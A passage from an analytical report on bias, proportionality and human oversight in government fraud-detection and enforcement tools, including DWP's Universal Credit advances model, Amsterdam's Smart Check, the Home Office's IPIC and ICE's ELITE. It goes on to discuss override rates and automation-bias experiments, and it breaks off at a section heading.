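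The gap also grew in the researchers' models when the aim was to recover wrongly paid credits instead of all unpaid tax, or when they limited the number of complicated returns. Complicated returns often involve business income and take more time and skill to audit, while a mistaken claim for a child can be handled by post. The IRS therefore had a practical reason for its choices, and pursuing larger sums would probably mean fewer audits with the same staff. But those choices are decisions about how to spend money, and they are hard to defend as a neutral consequence of who breaks the rules.

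In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then IRS commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial research supported the finding that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September he promised to substantially cut postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and to test changes to how the IRS selects cases. Fewer audits will spare many Black claimants, but they could still make up 43% of those audited, so closing the gap in audit rates among claimants would depend on the changes to selection.

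### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit usually wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to look for fraudulent requests. The model is trained on the outcomes of past requests. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay.

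DWP first analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but did not publish the results, because it thought they could help fraudsters. According to the National Audit Office, DWP's annual report said only that there were no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a redacted version of the analysis, released under freedom of information law, acknowledged a statistically significant disparity in outcomes. DWP could find a disparity and still have no immediate concerns, but the public could not judge whether it was right. DWP briefed MPs on the results in private in June 2025.

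The next assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is much more informative. It covers the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. For each group, DWP calculated how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely a referral was to be correct, counting it as correct if the caseworker refused to pay. It divided both rates for each group by those of a comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely.

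| Claims | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
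| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The 49-fold figure is the most striking but probably the least important, because people over 66 made up only 0.1% of the requests. They can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit. The model referred people aged 55 to 65, a far larger group, nearly three times as often as people in the comparison group, but caseworkers confirmed the suspicions only 58% as often.

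Whether the model is fair by nationality depends on the measure used. Referrals of foreign nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of British nationals (the difference between 0.97 and 1 was not statistically significant), so the model passes a test of equal hit rates. But foreign nationals were referred more than twice as often. If the hit rates are equal, the share of requests that were legitimate but still referred must also have been more than twice as high for foreign nationals. DWP accepted that this needed attention and promised to retrain the model.

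### How DWP decides that a gap is acceptable

DWP regards an outcome as good if the referral and correct-referral figures are consistent, which seems to mean that both are above 1 or both are below it. This is a weak test, and it gives an odd result for couples. The model referred couples slightly less often than single people, and referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP counted this as a good outcome because both figures were below 1.

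Suppose 20% of referrals of single claimants were correct. The figure for couples would then be just under 5%. If a given number of requests from single claimants led to 1,000 referrals, 800 would be wrong. The same number of requests from couples would lead to 830 referrals, about 790 of them wrong. The model would thus wrongly refer couples about as often as single people, but detect only a fifth as much fraud among them. The same reasoning applies to people who reported an illness, whose referrals were correct about half as often.

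Couples' lower hit rate does not prove that the model flags them at a lower level of risk than single claimants. The average covers requests that score far above the threshold as well as those that barely reach it. Single claimants may have a higher average because they include more of the obvious frauds, such as invented identities, while requests near the threshold are equally risky in both groups. To find out, DWP would have to compare the two groups' hit rates among requests with similar scores, and it has not published those figures.

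DWP describes refused requests as confirmed fraud, but a caseworker might refuse one because the claimant could not produce a document in time. Newcomers may find it harder to produce documents than people with British records do. If so, some false flags would be counted as fraud. The hit rate for foreign nationals would then be too high, and its apparent equality with the rate for British nationals would be misleading. The model is retrained on these outcomes, so such mistakes could also affect later referrals.

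Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that DWP could test. DWP analyses its optional equality questionnaire only if at least 70% of a group gives usable answers, and too few of the claimants referred by the model gave them. Caution about low response rates is sensible, but it leaves DWP with no published evidence about race, sex or disability. Its statement that there is minimal concern about discrimination therefore cannot be based on measurements of these characteristics. The figures on reported illness are not a substitute for data on disability because, as DWP points out, many illnesses fall outside the legal definition.

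### Is the model worth keeping?

DWP defends keeping the model partly by comparing it with the alternatives. It could ask every applicant for evidence before paying, but this would burden all of them. Until DWP introduced the model and other data checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance, according to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A system that spares most people this burden is a real improvement.

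DWP also says that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection. It describes the control group as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP took the same percentage of each kind of request, which would make the control group a representative sample of all requests. It cannot mean that half the group was high-risk and half low-risk, because even a perfect model could find fraud at most twice as often as such a group.

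A referral usually delays payment to approved claimants by a day, but DWP gives no figure for the slowest cases. An advance is for people who need money before their first payment, so a few long delays could do more harm than many short ones. The National Audit Office says that claimants also have to find and send extra evidence, and that groups the model refers too often do more of this work.

The model's direct savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), then the department's top official, put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The auditor's figure is £4.4 million, or around £630 per refusal, slightly more than the average advance of about £570. Nobody can compare these savings with the cost of the model, because DWP does not separate that cost from its other spending on data analysis.

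DWP says the model contributed to more than halving this type of fraud. Fraudsters made around 100,000 false requests, worth £100 million to £150 million, over 18 months before the department tightened its controls. The estimate for 2021-22 was down to between £20 million and £85 million, despite a wider definition of fraud, but the model started work only after that year ended. The estimate for 2024-25 is between £0 and £60 million, which overlaps with the 2021-22 range, so fraud may not have fallen while the model was running. Schofield gives most of the credit to DWP's controls as a whole. Some fraudsters may have given up because they expected to be caught, and the £4.4 million would not include them.

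The department has not published the model's hit rate, but a rough estimate is possible. At most £60 million of the £0.8 billion in advances, or 7.5%, was fraud or error. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, and the model was 2.9 times as good as chance, its hit rate would be about 22%. The 7,000 refusals would then imply about 32,000 referrals in three years, of which caseworkers approved about 25,000. The real numbers may be quite different, because the 7.5% is a share of money, not of requests, and comes from the top of a wide range. A lower rate of fraud would mean more false flags for each refusal.

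DWP could replace this guess with a measured figure. Schofield wrote that the department has no formal random programme to measure the share of fraudulent requests, but the control group already includes randomly chosen requests. The group may be too small for a precise estimate, though the public would learn more from even an imprecise hit rate than from a ratio to an unpublished number.

### The critics and the citizens' rights monitor

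Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports objections from two organisations, including the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Its Caroline Selman thinks the small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. This seems right, since DWP justifies the tool by the scale of fraud. Trendall adds that refusals amount to less than 0.2% of advances, but that figure is weak evidence either way, because the model is supposed to leave nearly all advances alone. The number of people wrongly referred for each fraud caught would be a better measure.

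Amnesty International objects that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and then used the lack of data as an excuse. As far as anyone knows, DWP did not design its questionnaire to avoid scrutiny, but it could collect better evidence, for example by surveying a sample of referred claimants after their cases had closed. DWP told Trendall that the model is three times better at identifying the risk of fraud and that "real people always make the final call". Neither point addresses Amnesty's objection, because a model can be accurate on average and still select one group too often, and the caseworker sees a request only after the model has referred it.

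The Administrative Fairness Lab said that earlier DWP tools flagged too many older, disabled and foreign claimants, according to IBTimes. The published figures for this model support that criticism for older and foreign claimants. But people who reported an illness were referred about a third as often as others, so if disabled people were flagged too often, it was probably by a different tool.

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a three-year investigation by the campaign group and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People into whether a DWP algorithm unfairly targeted disabled claimants. They found that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring cases, as with the advances model. Foxglove could not show that the algorithm decided any claims and ended its challenge, but still criticised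 DWP's secrecy. Hiding the score probably protects claimants from caseworkers who would otherwise assume it was right.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a statutory body, has also closed an inquiry into reports that certain nationalities might be at a disadvantage when they asked for advances. The IMA protects the rights of citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements. In August 2026, after visiting DWP and reviewing classified material, it decided to take no further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage.

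The monitor saw evidence that the public has not, and it may be right. But foreign nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, and if the model does not use nationality, other fields must be producing the difference. Those fields could be proxies for nationality or signs of fraud that happen to be more common among newcomers. DWP's published figures also combine all foreign nationals. EU citizens might be referred no more often than Britons while other foreigners are referred much more often. That would be consistent with the monitor's finding, which does not cover people outside its remit.

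DWP planned to describe the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness during 2026. Its permanent secretary wrote to MPs about that assessment on 10 July, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The useful test will be whether the gaps for age and nationality have narrowed, and whether new ones have opened for other characteristics, as they did in Amsterdam.

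### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it designed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), who followed the project for *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, report that the city consulted experts, tested for bias and let outsiders examine the model. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model used 15 inputs, which excluded nationality, gender and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcode.

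The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones, so removing the obvious proxies had evidently not been enough to prevent this. The model may also have learned officials' habits from those investigations.

The city then reweighted the training data. The usual method makes group and outcome statistically unrelated, by giving each case a weight equal to the expected number of such cases divided by the actual number. Here is an invented set of 400 investigations, in which 40% of all cases involved a violation:

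| Past cases | Actual number | Number expected at 40% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, violation | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Foreign, no violation | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Dutch, violation | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Dutch, no violation | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |

After weighting, the violation rate is 40% in both groups, so the model is less likely to associate features common among foreigners with violations. The method works well if the original difference came from biased investigations, but it overcorrects if the difference was partly real. In Amsterdam's tests on old data, the correction greatly reduced the bias.

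In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias came back, but this time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The city had wanted fewer and better-aimed investigations, but the model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at identifying the ones who needed investigation.

The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros. An advisory council representing benefit recipients had opposed the model throughout, partly because the council doubted that applicants should be treated as potential fraudsters. The pilot did not settle that argument, but it gave the city a simpler reason to stop, because the model was no more accurate than staff and so offered little benefit to justify its risks.

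Amsterdam's pilot shows that a correction which works on past cases may fail on new ones, so an agency has to keep measuring bias after it starts to use a model. The city found the new bias in three months because it had planned to check for it. This doesn't prove that nobody can build a fair model. The pilot was small, only some of the applications were flagged, and part of the new bias could have been chance. New applicants may also have differed from the people in the old investigations.

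### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or made them repay ruinous sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The algorithm caused only part of the harm, though people often cite the affair as an example of what a biased algorithm can do.

From 2013 the administration used a model to score applications for the risk of error, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand without being told why the model had picked them. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, explains that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The unequal treatment therefore came from using nationality directly rather than through a subtle proxy. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

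The heavy debts came mainly from how the administration and the courts applied the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit, even if only a few hundred euros were missing. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. A parent who could not prove €300 of her payments could therefore owe €10,000 or more, whether the administration had selected her using a model, because of a tip-off or at random.

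Officials made things worse by stopping payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency the parents had used. They also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Many victims came to the administration's attention through these group investigations rather than the risk model. A fairer model would have selected people more evenly, but those selected would still have faced debts they could not repay. With milder rules, the biased model would still have discriminated but would have ruined far fewer lives.

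### Sweden's suspended model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of cases from 2017. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

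The data included some randomly selected claims, so the journalists could compare the flags with the error rates in each group. They found that compliant people in these groups were also more likely to be flagged, which a higher error rate alone would not necessarily justify. But some gap of this kind is unavoidable when the true error rates differ, as the example of groups A and B shows. The agency argued that the model only selected cases and that its investigators made the decisions.

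Those investigators could hold up payments and check a parent's account with employers or schools. The agency had given them these powers to deal with suspected fraud, but many of the errors they found may have been honest mistakes, such as claiming for the wrong day. A model trained on such cases cannot easily tell a dishonest parent from a confused one, and it was the agency that chose to investigate both for fraud. The agency has since suspended the model.

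## What the officer sees and how the screen steers the choice

DWP and the Swedish agency both defended their models by pointing out that officials make the decisions. The strength of that defence depends on whether officials have a real chance of reaching a different answer, and the screen affects that chance. Even when software doesn't make the decision, it can influence the result through the order of the cases, the cases it leaves out, the answer it suggests, the facts it shows first and the work it takes to disagree.

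### Order, cut-offs, defaults and effort

Suppose an inspector has 40 cases on her worklist and time for ten. She is free to start with number 25, but she would have to open the file to find out whether the case was worth a visit. She will therefore probably start at the top, and the order of the list will determine which ten firms she visits.

An official who reviews a worklist can protect people who complied by dropping cases that the tool flagged wrongly. But her review does almost nothing to find violators whose cases fell below the cut-off and never appeared on her screen.

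A default is what happens if the official changes nothing. If a form arrives with "suspend payment" already filled in, the official has to change it to "continue payment" to keep the money flowing. The default probably matters most in borderline cases, where the official has no strong view.

The layout of a file can also affect the decision. If the screen opens with a claimant's three missed appointments and the hospital letter that explains them is behind a fourth tab, an official in a hurry may never see the letter. A different screen could present the same facts but open with the letter.

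Rejecting a recommendation can also take longer than accepting it. Suppose an officer has 60 recommendations to review and spends six minutes reading each file. If accepting a recommendation takes one more minute, she can accept all 60 in seven hours. If rejecting one takes four minutes and she rejects 20, she needs eight hours. She could save the extra hour by reading less carefully or rejecting less often, and a count of completed cases would not show that she had done either.

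An agency can't entirely avoid steering its officials, since every list has an order and every form has a layout. It may also have a good reason to make them explain a rejection, because the explanations help it find bad rules. But it can choose which answer takes more work, and it usually makes sense to require more work for the answer that would do more damage if wrong.

### Workload, targets and blame

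DWP's review agents spend most of a day on each claim, long enough to open every tab. An officer with 60 files a day is more likely to follow the given order, accept the default and rely on the first screen.

Targets affect which shortcut the officer takes. If managers count completed cases, she has a reason to give whichever answer is quicker. If they count penalties or removals, she has a reason to accept the recommendations that lead to them, even where rejecting is just as quick. A weekly chart of each officer's results may have the same effect as a written target.

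Fear of blame mostly pushes officials towards following the tool. If an officer dismisses a flag and the person goes on to hurt someone, the log will show the warning, the time and her name. If she follows a false flag, most of the harm falls on the person she checks, who may never learn that there was a flag. If she thinks being blamed for a dismissed flag would be 100 times as bad as wasting an hour on a needless check, she will follow any flag with more than a 1% chance of being right. Her agency might prefer her to spend the hour on something else unless the chance was at least 20%, but she would have to explain the dismissed flag herself.

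### How IPIC fills a caseworker's queue

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick people for immigration enforcement and recommend what to do next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's redacted manuals through freedom of information requests. The group's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, dates the first pilot to 2016 and the live version to October 2018. The department later paid to expand the tool, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (2023).

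The Home Office's IPIC tool involves no machine learning, although Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024) calls it "AI-based". The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on freedom of information disputes, that the tool "is not trained", and Privacy International accepts this. Officials write what the department calls business rules. Each rule includes or excludes people according to fixed conditions and recommends an action for those who remain.

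The Home Office keeps the conditions secret, but a hypothetical rule might select everyone who has lost an appeal, holds a valid passport and reports regularly to an immigration office, and recommend preparing their removal. A tool like this cannot learn officials' past habits from training data, as Amsterdam's model may have done, but it can still influence the officials who use it now.

The data available to IPIC include a person's name, date of birth, gender, nationality, contact details, travel documents and immigration history. They also include criminal records, past detention, location-tracking data, markers of poor health or vulnerability, and links to other people. "Barriers" are obstacles to removal, such as a pending asylum claim.

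Privacy International identified six sets of rules. One is for preparing people for removal, and another is for people refused status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay. Others are for tracing people who have lost contact with the Home Office, or for referring people to bodies such as the National Health Service and DWP, which may then charge them for treatment or stop their benefits. The Home Office has told inspectors that IPIC's uses include detaining people when they come in to report.

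The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) covers the removal rules. A "manager" (anyone with a certain level of access) creates a work group for one type of action. She can filter the recommendations by age range, reporting date and region, and include or exclude particular nationalities. She also chooses the group's order of priority.

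The Home Office's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights. A deportation flight can take only people whom the destination country will accept, so filtering by nationality makes sense for that purpose. But nothing in the disclosed parts of the manual restricts the filter to flights, and a manager could use it to put one nationality at the front of the queue for some other reason. Privacy International argues that this may be direct discrimination. Finding such discrimination would require checking which filters managers set and why, because they pick nationality from a menu and a test of the rules for bias would miss it.

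If a manager clicks "Set filters and allocate all", IPIC keeps adding people who start to meet the filter criteria and removing those who stop meeting them, until a manager ends the allocation. Caseworkers then click "Get Next", and IPIC opens the highest-priority case in their work groups, so they don't have to choose a case or know why it came first.

The manual also says managers can keep certain recommendations from their teams by filtering them out or sending them to a work group with no caseworkers. This lets one manager decide, at least temporarily, what happens to a whole category of people without anybody opening a file, though it may be a sensible way to set aside unsuitable cases.

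### Accept, reject or hold

When a caseworker opens a recommendation, she sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers, harm, family and vulnerability. The Home Office also instructs her to check its main casework systems. She can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

| | Accept | Reject | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required | No | Yes, from a list | Yes, from a list |
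| Other steps | Confirm that the main casework system is up to date | Explain the reason, and correct other records where needed | Explain the reason, and return to the case later |
| Time to change the answer | 5 days | 20 days | No limit |

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) describes the missing reason and the shorter time limit as "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. The first point is fairly convincing, because a caseworker has to choose a reason when rejecting a recommendation to prepare someone's removal, but not when accepting it. The extra work may be small, though, since the written explanation is optional according to Privacy International's own account of the caseworker manual.

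The time limits are weaker evidence. A caseworker has four times as long to reverse a rejection as an acceptance, which does more to help the department recover people she wrongly let go than to help people she wrongly accepted. But the limits are the number of days a case stays on each tab, and accepted cases may leave sooner because work on them has begun. Nobody has published a test of whether either feature changes what caseworkers choose.

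In the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if they think the action is inappropriate, and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, since staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was ruling on what the department could keep secret and did not study how caseworkers behave.

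The manual supports the claim that accepting a recommendation does not trigger anything by itself. However, when a caseworker accepts one, IPIC prompts her to confirm that she has already recorded any updates in the main system. Because the same person can complete both steps within a few minutes, requiring both adds little scrutiny.

The guidance is less detailed for people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme. According to Privacy International, the manual for these cases requires caseworkers to check other records before changing a decision, but not before making one. For referrals to other public bodies, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, which is a safeguard. They must also alert the team that writes the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". The alert may only be meant to find faulty rules, but a caseworker who knows about it could become reluctant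 to reject cases, even without a target. It might also be worth alerting the team when a group of caseworkers accepts every case.

Critics told Eastern Eye that caseworkers may rubber-stamp the recommendations. The manuals show how that could happen, but not how often it does. Whether any of this legally counts as an automated decision is a separate question.

### A review form with two answers

The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool offered caseworkers a narrower choice. The department has a legal duty to track most people on immigration bail who face deportation, and its policy is to review each case every quarter. It began using the tool in these reviews in November 2022. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, it carried out 1,768 reviews and says it used the tool in all of them.

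People under monitoring either wear a GPS tag on the ankle or carry a GPS device that scans their fingerprints several times a day. The tool could recommend keeping someone on the ankle tag, which it marked red, or moving them to the handheld device, which it marked green. It could not recommend ending monitoring. Caseworkers could reject a recommendation, and the training materials ask them to consider whether monitoring is still necessary, but the tool had no standard form for ending it.

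A review went roughly like this:

1. The caseworker entered the person's identification number, and the tool filled in her name, gender, sentence and harm score.
2. The caseworker recorded any health problems or other vulnerabilities, and whether there was evidence for them.
3. She entered uncharged batteries, attempts to tamper with the tag, new convictions and missed appointments.
4. She recorded whether removal was imminent and whether there were any other serious risks.
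5. The tool produced a review form with its recommendation, which she could accept or reject.

The harm score, which went up to 600, was meant to reflect the seriousness of the person's offence. It placed the person in one of five tiers, each with a minimum period on each device. A score in the second-highest tier usually corresponded to a sentence of about six years and meant 12 months on the ankle tag and 30 months on the handheld device. The Home Office calls these figures indicative but has not explained how it calculates the score. The caseworker had to check that the minimum period was over, but Privacy International found no step at which the caseworker checked the score itself. An error in the score could keep someone on an ankle tag for months, even if the caseworker did everything else correctly.

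Someone could come off the ankle tag early because they were vulnerable. If a sufficiently senior official supported the change, the form skipped the questions about compliance. But even the best medical evidence could lead only to the handheld device, so a doctor's letter explaining why a patient could not cope with constant tracking would at most have changed how she was tracked.

The tool also drafted the reasons for moving someone to the handheld, or "non-fitted", device (NFD): "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned to an NFD". A caseworker may well have weighed the case and agreed with the wording, but anyone reading the form later could not tell from that sentence whether she had.

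The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International doubts that use stopped, because in May 2024 the department wrote to a law firm about a review in which staff had used an automated support tool. The letter doesn't settle the question, since redactions hide the date of the review, which may have taken place before August 2023. But the department's bail policy of January 2025 still allows for a tool of this kind, so the department could bring the design back.

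### A map that rates addresses

ELITE, the Palantir tool that the US immigration agency ICE uses to find people, steers officers' choice of where to go. It shows them a map of people they might deport and lets them pick a location, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, which published a version of the guide. IPIC, by contrast, shows a caseworker one person at a time and recommends an action.

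An officer who selects someone on the map sees a file with a photograph, a date of birth, a last known address and a confidence score from 0 to 100. According to IBTimes UK, the score rates how reliable the address is, so a score of 95 means the person probably lives there. It does not estimate whether the person is dangerous or has broken the law, and the map has a separate heading for criminality. An officer who took the number for a risk score would be mistaken, because someone with a steady job and a long lease might easily score higher than a fugitive.

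404 Media's *'ELITE'* reported that ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it could detain may live. The evidence includes sworn testimony in an Oregon court case from an officer identified as JB, in a unit that looks for fugitives. He compared ELITE to Google Maps and said that officers would go to "a more dense population", according to 404 Media, which bought the transcript. He contrasted this with a house marked by a single pin, which might have only a 10% chance of being the person's home.

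Density understandably appeals to a team that wants to make arrests. Suppose one street has ten pins, each with a 30% chance that the address is right, and a house across town has one pin with an 80% chance. The team can expect to find three of its targets on the street and 0.8 at the house. If the ten addresses are independent, the chance of finding at least one person on the street is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The street is therefore the better choice for the team, even though each address on it is less likely to be right than the one across town.

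But on the street the team should also expect seven of the ten addresses to be wrong, and other people may live there. Much of the harm from choosing by density falls on those people. Biometric Update argues that ELITE favours sending officers to a neighbourhood over certainty about one address. The testimony supports this, but it comes from a single officer, and the user guide does not record how often other teams work the same way. The map does not force anyone to choose the street. An agency that wanted fewer visits to the wrong homes could show officers only addresses above a certain confidence score, but it would miss some of the people it is looking for.

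### How often officials override the tool

Agencies often answer worries about steering by saying that staff can override the tool. Few of them publish how often staff do so.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Officials could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

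In Spain, police officers use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. They fill in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. The research organisation Eticas reported in a 2022 audit that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases. They overrode it in the other 5%, almost nine times the rate among the Polish officials.

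The two figures are not really comparable, because Spanish officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. The 5% therefore includes only officers who thought the software had underestimated the danger. Those who thought it had overestimated the danger had to leave the level unchanged, so they appear in the statistics as having agreed.

British caseworkers approve nearly four in five of the requests that DWP's advances model refers to them, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. This doesn't show that they are more independent than Spanish police officers, because the model only flags requests for them to investigate, whereas VioGén gives officers an answer.

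A low override rate also fits very different standards of work. Here are three invented offices, each of which handles 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20 of them:

| Office | Recommendations that were wrong | Wrong ones that officials corrected | Right ones that officials spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| East | 250 | 20 | 0 | 230 |
| South | 25 | 0 | 20 | 45 |

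North, East and South all report an override rate of 2%. Officials in North have an accurate tool and catch most of its mistakes. Those in East miss nearly all the mistakes, perhaps because they trust the tool too much or have no time to check. Officials in South use their own judgement, but this makes the results worse. A higher rate would be just as ambiguous, since an office that overrides 30% of recommendations might be correcting a poor tool or acting on prejudice.

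The override rate can also miss disagreement. An official who dislikes a result may be able to get a different one by changing an answer she entered, which won't count as an override. Or she may accept a recommendation and then not act on it.

The Home Office could publish override rates for IPIC fairly easily, because the tool already counts acceptances, rejections and holds for each rule and lets managers download a list of who made each decision and when. Publishing the totals would probably not help anyone evade enforcement, because a rejection rate reveals little about the conditions in a rule. A rule whose recommendations caseworkers almost never reject would be a good one to examine first. But someone would have to sample the cases and work out the right answer in each to find out whether the office using the rule resembles North or East.

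## Automation bias and selective use of advice in experiments

Agencies seldom know which of a tool's recommendations were wrong. In experiments, researchers can deliberately include incorrect recommendations and count how often people follow them despite contradictory evidence in front of them.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Acting on a wrong prompt is an error of commission. For example, a caseworker might stop a payment because a tool flagged undeclared savings, although a letter in the file shows that the money belongs to the claimant's mother. Overlooking a problem because no prompt appeared is an error of omission. The caseworker might instead find the savings in order and close the file without noticing that the claimant is getting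 too little for her rent.

Errors of omission probably matter more for a worklist. A pilot who gets no warning can still check the gauges, but an official never sees the cases the tool leaves out, so she will miss any violations among them however alert she is.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment, which compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions.

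*Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

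| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 with no prompt | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 65% figure has no comparison because the students without the aid received no wrong instructions. The 41% figure is better evidence of automation bias because the students without the aid faced the same six events and missed almost none.

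The aid was still useful overall. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer on the other 12, a net gain of 5. At these rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed more than about a fifth of the time. This assumes that people would still rely on it as much and that all mistakes are equally serious, which is rarely true in enforcement.

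Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

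### Why people follow a machine they could check

Checking takes attention, and the students were already busy with the joystick. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the prompt as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves.

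When a machine is usually right, people also come to see checking it as a waste of time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an agency improves its tool, its staff may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

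Trust cannot be the whole explanation, though. The students in the flight simulator underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Following instructions without checking the gauges makes some sense if looking at a gauge would spoil their aim with the joystick. It is reasonable to follow an instruction that is probably right in a simulator, but much less so when a mistake stops somebody's income.

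People may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as they tend to make less effort in a group. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). But these results come from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the flights, and those who had relied on the aid may have said they trusted it to explain their behaviour.

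If sharing a task weakens responsibility, adding a second person may not restore it. Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in how many of six unprompted events they missed, which averaged 1.85. Neither training that explained automation bias nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference to these omissions. The co-pilots had to do sums as well as watch instruments, but a second official in a busy office will usually have other work too.

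### Advice that fits a stereotype

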